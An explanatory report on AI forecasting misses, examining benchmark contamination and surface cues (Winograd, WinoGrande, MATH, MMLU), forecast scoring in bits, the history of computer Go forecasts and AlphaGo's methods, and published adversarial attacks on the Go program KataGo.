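# AI forecast misses on milestones with no exploitable benchmark

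## The easy-benchmark explanation and the tests it cannot cover

A benchmark is a standard task with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Many benchmarks are static test sets, in which every system gets the same questions with known answers. Their scores are public and dated, which makes them convenient to forecast, and forecasters have often guessed too low. The systems may have improved faster than people expected, or the tests may have been easier than they looked, so that the scores overstated the systems' abilities.

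A forecasting contest that began in August 2021 is a clear case. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran it with his group on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. About 60 to 70 people forecast the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains mathematics competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests image classification when an attacker slightly alters the pictures to make the classifier err.

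| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by 30 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that the crowd had given a 90% chance of containing them. When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9% of MATH, and the crowd didn't expect 52% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that was too fast. A Google model reached 50.3% on the day the 2022 question closed. In a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. Progress stayed fast after that. Barnett (2021) had posed the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, and the answer was 94.8% when it closed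 at the start of 2025.

Poor forecasting is one possible explanation for the misses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, later thought that wider distributions might have prevented the miss on MMLU, but almost certainly not his own miss on MATH. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Steinhardt paid separately and that worked without the limit, had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Researchers hardly seem to have expected the result either. Import AI (2021), a newsletter on AI research, titled a March issue "The unbeatable MATH benchmark".

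Two results complicate the easy-benchmark explanation. Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than the crowd expected, though within its range. Forecasts for 2023 were also more accurate, according to Steinhardt's follow-up that year, *AI forecasting two years in*. In July 2022 he had published his own distributions for the coming year. The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH within their range but missed MMLU again. So people could forecast these scores tolerably well once they had seen one large jump, and any flaw in a test did not make its scores permanently unpredictable.

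### The explanation and its best evidence

According to the easy-benchmark explanation, forecasters were surprised because systems could pass a test without the ability that people took it to measure. A small piece of algebra makes the claim easier to handle. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on how benchmarks lose their value, write a system's score roughly as

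$$s = q + \xi + \text{noise},$$

where $q$ is the system's real quality and $\xi$ is any systematic gap between quality and score. One source of $\xi$ is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data. Another is the surface cue, a pattern in the wording or format of a question that gives away the answer without the intended reasoning. On the easy-benchmark explanation, forecasters had roughly the right idea of $q$, and what ran away from them was $\xi$.

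The best evidence that $\xi$ can be large comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a test of common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the changed wording switches which noun phrase the pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Levesque's rules exclude pairs that a reader could resolve without understanding the situation. For example, they exclude a sentence about a racecar and a school bus in which one is "going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so guessing scores 50%, while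 people score around 95%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the challenge's only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November the record was 90.1%. The paper, whose co-authors Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped Levesque develop the test, denies that any system had thereby acquired common sense. In a February 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that engineers would find "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

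Tricks may have produced some of the 90%, because part of the set was faulty from the start. An earlier audit had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple word association. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof, since people repair roofs more often than trees.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, went further and changed the scoring. They gave a point only when a model resolved both sentences of a pair, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, the score of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained on similar sentences, fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. A model that got 89.71% of sentences right and made its errors at random would resolve both sentences of a pair about 80% of the time (0.8971 squared is 0.805), so the drop does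 not by itself show that RoBERTa was relying on cues.

Their second check is better evidence. They cut the two noun phrases out of each sentence, leaving nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still asked the model to choose. It got both twins right in 40.35% of pairs, when guessing would have given 25%, so the remaining words contained some cue to the answer. On single sentences it scored 60.72%, and the gap between that and the 50% expected from guessing is about a quarter of its normal margin. The check detects only cues that survive the cutting, so the true share could be larger. Even so, it leaves most of the 90% unexplained.

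Leaks also played some part. Elazar and colleagues point out that the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, included some of the Winograd questions. They also tested models with no training on Winograd-style sentences. The best of these resolved 57.61% of the Winograd pairs. On WinoGrande, a newer set, it resolved only 20.83% of the pairs, which is no better than chance.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues tried to repair the test in *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new sentences, then filtered them by machine. The filter used a RoBERTa model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of those lists. If the classifiers picked the right answer for a sentence at least three times in four, the filter treated that answer as too predictable from the numbers. It discarded the most predictable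 of these sentences, up to 500 at a time, and repeated the process until few remained to discard. The filter flagged one pair of sentences about a monkey who loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A reader can work out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word with the thing he loved, without knowing anything about monkeys.

On the filtered set, people scored 94% and the best systems scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they received. A method that scored 90.1% on the old sentences lost at least eleven points on the new ones. The filter itself caused some of that loss, because it was based on RoBERTa and removed sentences that RoBERTa could easily solve. About a year later, UNICORN, a system from the same research group, scored 91.28% on WinoGrande, which closed most of the gap with people.

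Even if cues inflated the Winograd scores of 2019, removing many of them in WinoGrande delayed near-human scores by about a year, which is a small correction for anyone who had expected the test to remain unsolved for decades. But WinoGrande is also a static test set, and its filter may have missed some cues. *WinoWhat* (2025) supports this objection. It reworded WinoGrande's sentences while keeping their meaning, and models' scores almost always dropped. They dropped even on sentences that were not in the training data, so memorisation of leaked questions cannot be the whole reason.

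The evidence on the Hypermind contest's benchmarks is thinner. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that MMLU questions are widely available online and tests whether rewording them lowers scores. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 58.8% on the original wording, 67.7% on a paraphrase, and 59.4% when the question described its subject indirectly. A model that relied on remembered phrasing should have scored lower on the reworded questions. But GPT-4o wrote the new versions itself, and a model may process its own wording easily, so this is weak evidence that it didn't rely on memory. The result also concerns a model released two years after the MMLU score that surprised forecasters. Steinhardt attributed the further rise on MATH, to 69.6%, mainly to a better-trained model and to practice on step-by-step solutions, but he was explaining the gain and had not checked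 the test for leaks.

### Three claims inside "it was easy"

No source found for this report directly applies the easy-benchmark explanation to a dated, numerical forecast such as Hypermind's. Kocijan and colleagues come closest. They write that language models did well at pronouns "in contrast to our expectations and predictions", and they treat this as a lesson in how people misjudge tests. But their predictions were about what a solution would require, and they gave no year or probability for it.

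They do draw a distinction that the casual remark "the benchmark was easy" hides. The remark can mean any of the following.

- **Leaks and cues.** The system had seen the answers, or something in the questions gave them away. New questions of the same kind would bring the score down.
- **A narrow score.** The system really does what the test asks, on new questions too, but forecasters had something broader in mind. Kocijan and colleagues call this the problem of the proxy: resolving pronouns stood in for common sense and turned out to be a poor stand-in.
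- **An undemanding task.** The system does the very thing that people forecast, and the experts were wrong about what doing it takes. In the Winograd case this was the assumption that because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, a machine must use it too.

The easy-benchmark explanation covers only leaks, cues and narrow scores. A rival explanation is that the task itself demanded less than the forecaster thought, although both make the same excuse sound natural. Suppose a forecaster says no program will translate novels well before 2050, because translation needs a full understanding of human life, and a program does it in 2030 without any such understanding. The test was sound, and the forecaster was wrong about what translation requires. Forecasters with false theories about what tasks require will keep being surprised, however good the tests are. The easy-benchmark explanation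 is more consoling because it implies that forecasts will improve as tests do.

The narrow-score claim is also limited because Hypermind asked its forecasters to predict the score on MATH, not how good machines would be at mathematics. Someone who expected shortcuts to work could have entered a higher number and won money. The explanation holds only if forecasters assumed that scoring 50% on MATH would take real mathematical skill and that such skill was years away. Steinhardt reasoned somewhat like this, writing in 2021 that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him.

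The contest's other two benchmarks fit the explanation only loosely. Adversarial CIFAR-10, in which an attacker works against the system, is the hardest of the four to pass by a shortcut, and forecasters were too optimistic about it, as we would expect if the explanation were right. But Something Something v2 is an ordinary static test set, and the crowd missed it by 2.3 points. Four benchmarks over one year are too few to show whether the explanation is right, and two of them moved for much the same reason, an advance in large language models. Milestones where leaks and cues help little are a better test.

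### What closes off leaks and cues

Three ways of judging a system do this, each by its own mechanism.

In adversarial play, a system competes against opponents who are trying to beat it, as AlphaGo did at the board game Go. There is no answer key to leak. A program can memorize openings, but within a few dozen moves the players usually reach a position that has never occurred before, and the right move depends on what the opponent does next. A program also cannot rely for long on a shortcut that works for the wrong reasons, because an opponent who notices it will steer the game into positions where it fails. This protection depends on how good the opponents are and how many games they play, so a short match can leave a serious weakness undiscovered.

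A blind assessment compares predictions with known answers that the organizers withhold from all entrants. Assessors judged the program AlphaFold this way, using protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but kept unpublished until the entrants sent in their predictions. Withholding the answers prevents them from leaking, and cues are of little help when a program must predict a detailed structure rather than choose between two nouns. However, a withheld answer may still look much like a published one.

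A fresh problem is one that became public only after the developers had built the system, so its answer cannot have been in the training data. The Winograd contest of 2016 showed why this matters. Most entrants had given their programs the particular knowledge that the published examples required, and those programs did no better than chance on new examples. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people then revised, proposes benchmarks with new questions every month, alongside test sets under strict access controls. The weakness of this approach is that a newly published problem can still closely resemble an old one.

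None of this weakens the claim that the task was less demanding than experts believed. If Go needs less than they thought, a program will win at it however hard its opponents play. The narrow-score explanation is also much weaker here, because people predicted when a program would beat a champion, and the test was to beat a champion. Kocijan and colleagues remark that nobody thought checkers, chess or Go essential to an intelligent agent, since most people do not excel at them and are no less intelligent for it. A miss on such a milestone is therefore hard to blame on a hidden gap between score and ability.

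Hard, but not impossible, since a test can be easy in more ways than by leaking. Four questions bring these out for any milestone.

1. **Could answers leak?** This covers the answers themselves and also near-copies of them in the training data.
2. **Could a system exploit a weakness of the test?** The Winograd sentences with their nouns cut out are the model for this. If a system does well when the intended reasoning is impossible, the test has a weakness.
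3. **Were the terms favourable?** Rules, time limits and hardware can all tilt a result. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. The score did not count, because the forecasting question ruled out calculators: in some competitions the answer is one of about a thousand whole numbers, and a short program can try them all.
4. **Was the difficulty lucky that year?** A static test set is equally hard every year. Fresh problems are not, and a kind selection can lift a system over a threshold that it would have missed twelve months earlier.

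A yes to either of the first two questions supports the easy-benchmark explanation. Favourable terms or a lucky year are a weaker objection, because the ability is still real, though smaller than the headline suggests, and the forecast was wrong by less than it seems.

### What counts as a miss

A forecast miss is an outcome that is far from a dated forecast or that the forecaster had given a low probability. The forecast has to name an event that others can check and a time by which it should happen, so "not for a very long time" is too vague to score. A machine that arrives ten years late is as much a miss as one that arrives ten years early. The error is measured in years for a date and points for a score, and bits are a convenient unit for a probability.

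A forecast's score is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% scores exactly one bit whatever happens. Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance that a program will win a certain competition by the end of next year, and Ben gives 40%. If the program wins, Ann scores $-\log_2 0.10 = 3.32$ bits and Ben scores $-\log_2 0.40 = 1.32$. The difference is two bits because Ben's probability was four times hers, and each doubling lowers the score by one bit. If the program does not win, Ann scores 0.15 bits for her 90% and Ben scores 0.74 for his 60%. Ann risks a much worse score than Ben's for a slightly better one, which is sensible if such programs really do fail nine times in ten. One win does not prove her wrong, because it takes the total score over many forecasts to separate bad judgement from bad luck.

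By this measure the Hypermind crowd did poorly in its first year. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves a 5% probability above its upper end, so a result there carries a penalty of about 4.3 bits, and this happened on two of the four questions. If the results had been independent and the intervals well calibrated, two or more results would have fallen outside their intervals about one time in twenty. But the same advance in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses count for somewhat less than two separate ones.

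## Computer Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures an opposing group by surrounding it completely. To even out a game, the weaker player starts with a handicap, an agreed number of extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have their own dan grades from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts games between people and programs, counts one professional grade as a third of a stone and places a 9-dan professional at 9 dan on the amateur scale.

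In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by five formal games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three games to none. According to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo* notes, before AlphaGo top professionals beat top programs even after giving them three extra stones.

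### The forecasts

In August 1997 players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, a message to a mailing list, took this to mean that they did not expect it soon. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, expected it to take about ten more years. In May 2014 a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post, reproduces Hsu's and Coulom's views from a *Wired* article whose writer suspected that even ten years was too optimistic.

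Others expected superhuman Go sooner. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the past improvement of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass the best humans in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. Both forecasts appear in Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which he wrote just before the Lee Sedol match.

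The longest forecast appears in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a first-person article by a former Scottish chess champion. His 1968 bet against the AI pioneer John McCarthy identifies him as David Levy. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994. After that, he repeatedly told people that programs would not reach world-champion level until around 2035. He withdrew this forecast a month before the Lee match.

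The table below compares these forecasts with what happened. It measures the error from the Fan Hui match for forecasts about winning without a handicap, and from the Lee Sedol match for forecasts about a champion or superhuman play.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Exchange players | August 1997 | 60% chance of a computer champion before 2020 | 0.74 bits |
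| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About ten years | 1 to 2 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | About 1 year too early |
| Voters at the Turing centenary, all but one | June 2012 | Ten years or more | At least 6 years too late, if read literally |
| Rémi Coulom | May 2014 | Maybe ten years | About 8½ years too late |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | Five years at most | None |
| David Levy | From about 1994 | About 2035 | About 19 years too late |

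The June 2012 vote is the hardest to score. At a panel during the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, a moderator asked the audience to raise their hands for the number of years until computers would win at Go, counting down from 90. A fair number of hands went up at ten. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man responded, and the audience laughed.

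The vote shows that the mood was pessimistic, but not how pessimistic. It also can't be treated as the forecast of the best minds in computing. Thirty-three winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were due to attend the celebration, but nobody recorded whose hands went up, and much of the audience seems never to have voted. The question was ambiguous too, because "ninety years" could mean "about ninety years from now" or "at some point within ninety years". Someone who raised a hand at ten may have meant "within ten", which was correct. Counting down from a high number probably pushed the answers up, and Ken Thompson, a computer-chess pioneer on the panel, had just warned the room about over-optimistic chess forecasts.

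The rest of the table doesn't show a consensus either. After the Fan Hui result, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought the win was a decade or more away. Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts, and called the evidence for this claim "cherry-picked and unscientific". He and others had said publicly, before anyone announced a result, that Coulom was too pessimistic. About a year earlier, specialists at a game-AI gathering had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. Still, Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone, and his forecast was off by more than eight years.

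### How AlphaGo chose its moves

From 2006 the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. To compare two moves, a program plays out thousands of quick, partly random games from each and counts the wins. It stores the positions it has visited in a tree and directs later games towards the moves that have done well so far. The method has two weaknesses in Go: there are far too many moves to try them all (361 at the start, against 20 in chess), and quick, partly random games are a poor guide to which player is ahead.

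*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind addressed each weakness with a neural network.

1. **Learning which moves to consider.** DeepMind trained a policy network on human games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict a strong player's next move. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself.
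2. **Learning who is ahead.** From self-play games, DeepMind trained a value network that looks at a position and estimates the result without playing the game out.
3. **Searching.** During a match, the program followed its tree downward from the current position. At each position $s$ it picked the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

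4. **Judging.** When the search reached a new position, the program averaged two opinions of it: the value network's estimate and the result of one quick playout. It passed that average back up the tree to update $Q$ for every move on the path.
5. **Moving.** When time ran out, the program played the move it had searched most often.

In the formula, $Q$ is the average result of the searches that have already gone through the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. At first $N$ is zero for every move, so the program looks at moves that a strong human might play. As $N$ grows, the bonus $u$ shrinks, and the choice depends mainly on $Q$. The program can still choose a move with a low $P$ if the few searches that go through it turn out well.

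The first step also removed Levy's main reason for naming 2035. He wrote that strong Go players often cannot say why a move is best. They talk of good "shape" without being able to define it, and he did not see how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from the experts. AlphaGo's network learned from the experts' moves, so its programmers did not need the explanations that Levy had wrongly thought the task required.

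The strong amateur player who wrote *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) had also once hoped that building a strong Go program would mean finding out how human thinking works. He gave up the idea in 2012, when a program that combined Monte Carlo search with hand-coded Go knowledge had already passed his level.

### The date that the trend gave

Because Go strength comes in stones, anyone could have plotted it against time. Zen, a leading program of the period, held a KGS rank of 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. This was faster than the long-run rate for Go programs, which had been about one stone a year. If the best professionals stand at 9 dan on the amateur scale, and progress continues at the slower, long-run rate, then the best program draws level with them in

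$$2012 + \frac{9-5}{1} = 2016.$$

Extrapolating from handicap games gives nearly the same date. According to computer-go.info, the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with nine extra stones in 2008, and Zen beat one of the world's best players with four in March 2012. By the site's convention, a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones, so at a gain of one stone a year, programs would have closed the gap with top players in September 2015.

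The inputs are uncertain by a stone or two. Readers of the 2012 blog post disagreed about how KGS ranks compare with European ones, and some put Zen at European 3 dan, which moves the date to 2018. But no reasonable choice of inputs gives Coulom's forecast of 2024 or Levy's of 2035, which were eight and nineteen years later than the central estimate of 2016. The people who raised their hands for ten years or more, taken literally, predicted a date at least six years later than that estimate.

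Misreading the ranking scale could also lead to a wrong forecast from the same trend. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might therefore beat the world champion in about a decade. His rate agrees with the calculation above, but his date is eight years later. One possible reason is that he counted each professional grade as a full rank. Amateur 5 dan is a little over one rank below the bottom of the professional scale, and there are eight more grades to the top, so at one step a year the climb would take about nine years. On computer-go.info's conversion, those eight grades are worth less than three stones.

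So far, extrapolating the trend seems clearly better than relying on intuition, but this was less obvious in 2014 because progress had slowed soon after 2012. In March 2012, a player in the Go forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* remarked that many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened". Progress then came close to stalling, and in May 2014 the usual handicap against a professional was still four stones, as in 2012. In September 2015, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, a blog by a Go researcher, reported an event at which three leading programs received handicaps of four, five and six stones against professionals. Two of the three won only one of their four games.

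Repeating the calculation in May 2014 with the old rate and a gap of four stones would have given 2018. The rate over the previous two years was close to zero, so using it would have given no date. Coulom's forecast of ten years implies 0.4 stones a year, which is between the two rates. The forecast missed, but it was a defensible reading of recent progress.

Trend extrapolation can also fail. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, written after AlphaGo's success, the computer scientist Ken Regan admitted that he had expected top human players to stay ahead of computers at Go until at least 2030. He too had a trend, a "Moore's Law of Games", which suggested a long wait. He had publicly hedged against that result, but not by enough. Yamashita's forecast therefore succeeded partly because he extrapolated the strength of Go programs themselves, and did so before the slowdown.

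Further evidence came in December 2014, after Coulom's forecast and before Bowling's, when Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional games. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. *MIT Technology Review* wrote in a headline that month that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Seven months earlier, a commenter on the blog post that quoted Coulom had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. He thought the approach would be interesting but "would not achieve state-of-the-art results".

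### Hardware, data and effort

AlphaGo ended the slowdown abruptly. In September 2015 the best public programs needed a handicap of at least four stones against professionals. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken at least four years. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

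Brundage argued that much of the jump came from resources. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many machines, and the smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip (GPU), was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. He could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although one from Facebook used 64 GPUs. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, which is the difference between a good amateur and a professional.

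DeepMind also benefited from having 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook, and a large collection of games from KGS. Other programs were also improving before the announcement. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with a neural network added, briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016. That put it about two stones below Lee, which halves the jump to his level.

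Brundage's adjustment is necessary to measure how much Go algorithms had improved, because comparing a program on a small computer with one on a cluster mixes gains from better algorithms with gains from more hardware. But he seems to have adjusted slightly too much. Silver and colleagues reported that their networks, with no search, played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs did with thousands of simulated games per move. Human games turned out not to be essential either. In October 2017 DeepMind described a version trained only by playing itself, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie.

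The adjustment does not excuse the forecasts, however, because Coulom and Levy predicted when a program would win without limiting the hardware it could use. Forecasters could have set such a limit. In 1997 John Tromp, a Dutch amateur, bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. When the time came, the two men agreed that the computer should cost no more than $5,000. Tromp won the match in 2010 four games to none, then lost to Zen three to one in January 2012.

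Forecasters missed the date partly because they did not foresee that a rich company would take up the problem. When Levy withdrew his forecast, he said he had not expected Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to work on Go. This mistake differs from trusting an easy test or misjudging what Go requires, since a forecaster could have understood the game perfectly and still assumed that small teams on small machines would keep doing the work. Brundage allowed that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but he thought forecasters should always have expected some gain beyond the trend once someone put serious money into the problem.

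The narrow range of professional skill also made the result look more sudden than it was. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. From 30 kyu to 9 dan is 38 ranks, which is consistent with gaining about a stone a year. The professional grades span only the last two and two-thirds stones. A program improving at the usual rate would go from its first even win over a weak professional to beating the strongest within three years. AlphaGo took about five months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol, who was about two and a third stones stronger. That was fast, but even at the usual rate, people who watched only for the first win over a professional would have seen a long wait followed by rapid progress.

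### The surprise came before the Lee Sedol match

DeepMind kept the October result secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in a company blog post, *AlphaGo*. Toby Manning, who refereed the games, had expected Fan Hui to win. He told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Scientific American as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that people assumed programs would reach professional level eventually, but "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so".

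The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* drew 131 forecasters. Their combined forecast was around 20% before the announcement and 90% at the close. Metaculus also scores forecasts over the whole life of a question, with zero being the score for a crowd that said 50% throughout. This crowd scored −4.4, equivalent to an average penalty of about 1.04 bits. The low early forecast is weaker evidence of surprise than it looks, because the question covered only one calendar year. Someone sure that a program would win by 2020 could reasonably have put 20% on 2016.

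By the eve of the Lee match, the surprise had largely passed. The Metaculus crowd gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, and the crowd on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, gave it 65%. Both figures had been fairly steady since early February. One Good Judgment Open participant gave AlphaGo 8%. He was a superforecaster, a title for generalists selected for past accuracy in forecasting tournaments. When another forecaster asked why he was so far below the people at 60% and more, he answered that the consensus is not always right and named several questions on which he had beaten it. He also admitted that part of the 8% was "playing the game", since the site scored people against one another. AlphaGo won, so his forecast had a log loss of 3.64 bits, compared with 0.64 for the Metaculus crowd and 0.62 for the Good Judgment Open crowd.

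Specialists were more doubtful than the crowds. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved checkers, said he would bet on the human, though he thought AlphaGo could reach the top "within a year or two". Brundage extrapolated the measured relation between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating to about five minutes of calculation per move. He found that the rating reached Lee Sedol's level and gave AlphaGo a very good chance. The experts who were told in January what AlphaGo had done were wrong about the March match by months, while those who had forecast without that knowledge were wrong by years.

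### Was the test easy?

Leaked answers cannot explain the result. Memorized openings cover only the early part of a game, and the later version, which had studied no human games, was even stronger.

The match terms favoured AlphaGo in hardware. For the match with Fan Hui, computer-go.info lists 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, whereas an event in November 2014 had used two-core laptops. The other terms were fair, or even strict. AlphaGo received no handicap stones, and Fan Hui had more time per move in the formal games than in the informal ones, of which he won two out of five. If the time limits favoured either side, the slower games helped the program.

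Five games are too few to rule out luck. If two players are equally strong, the chance that a given one of them wins at least four of five games is $(5+1)/2^5$, or about 19%, so the Lee match alone does not prove that AlphaGo was the better player. Adding the three games against Ke Jie strengthens the evidence, because an even player would win at least seven of eight with a probability of $(8+1)/2^8$, or 3.5%, although DeepMind had improved the program between the matches. Grace dates top human level to 2017, relying on the October version's 89 wins in 100 as well as on the match with Ke Jie. Moving the milestone from March 2016 to 2017 makes Coulom's and Levy's forecasts about a year more accurate. It also makes Hsu's 2007 guess almost exactly right, even though he had doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in the winning machine.

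The matches may still have had a weakness that the program could exploit. Before the Lee match, David Silver, who led the work at DeepMind, told *Nature* that people have "a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that his team could not train against. Neither Fan Hui nor Lee Sedol found a trick that worked reliably, though six years after the Lee match researchers found one that worked against other superhuman programs.

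### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's self-taught successors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict replies while searching for a move. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

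The first version of the attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer rules for counting territory favoured the attacker. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. After they retrained it, the attacker exposed a much more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

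More search reduced KataGo's vulnerability but did not eliminate it. Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it.

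People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack on several other leading programs.

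KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. For one of their own, they trained an attacker and KataGo in turn against each other for nine rounds. They then trained the existing attackers further, or trained new ones, against each defended program.

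| KataGo's defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
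| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

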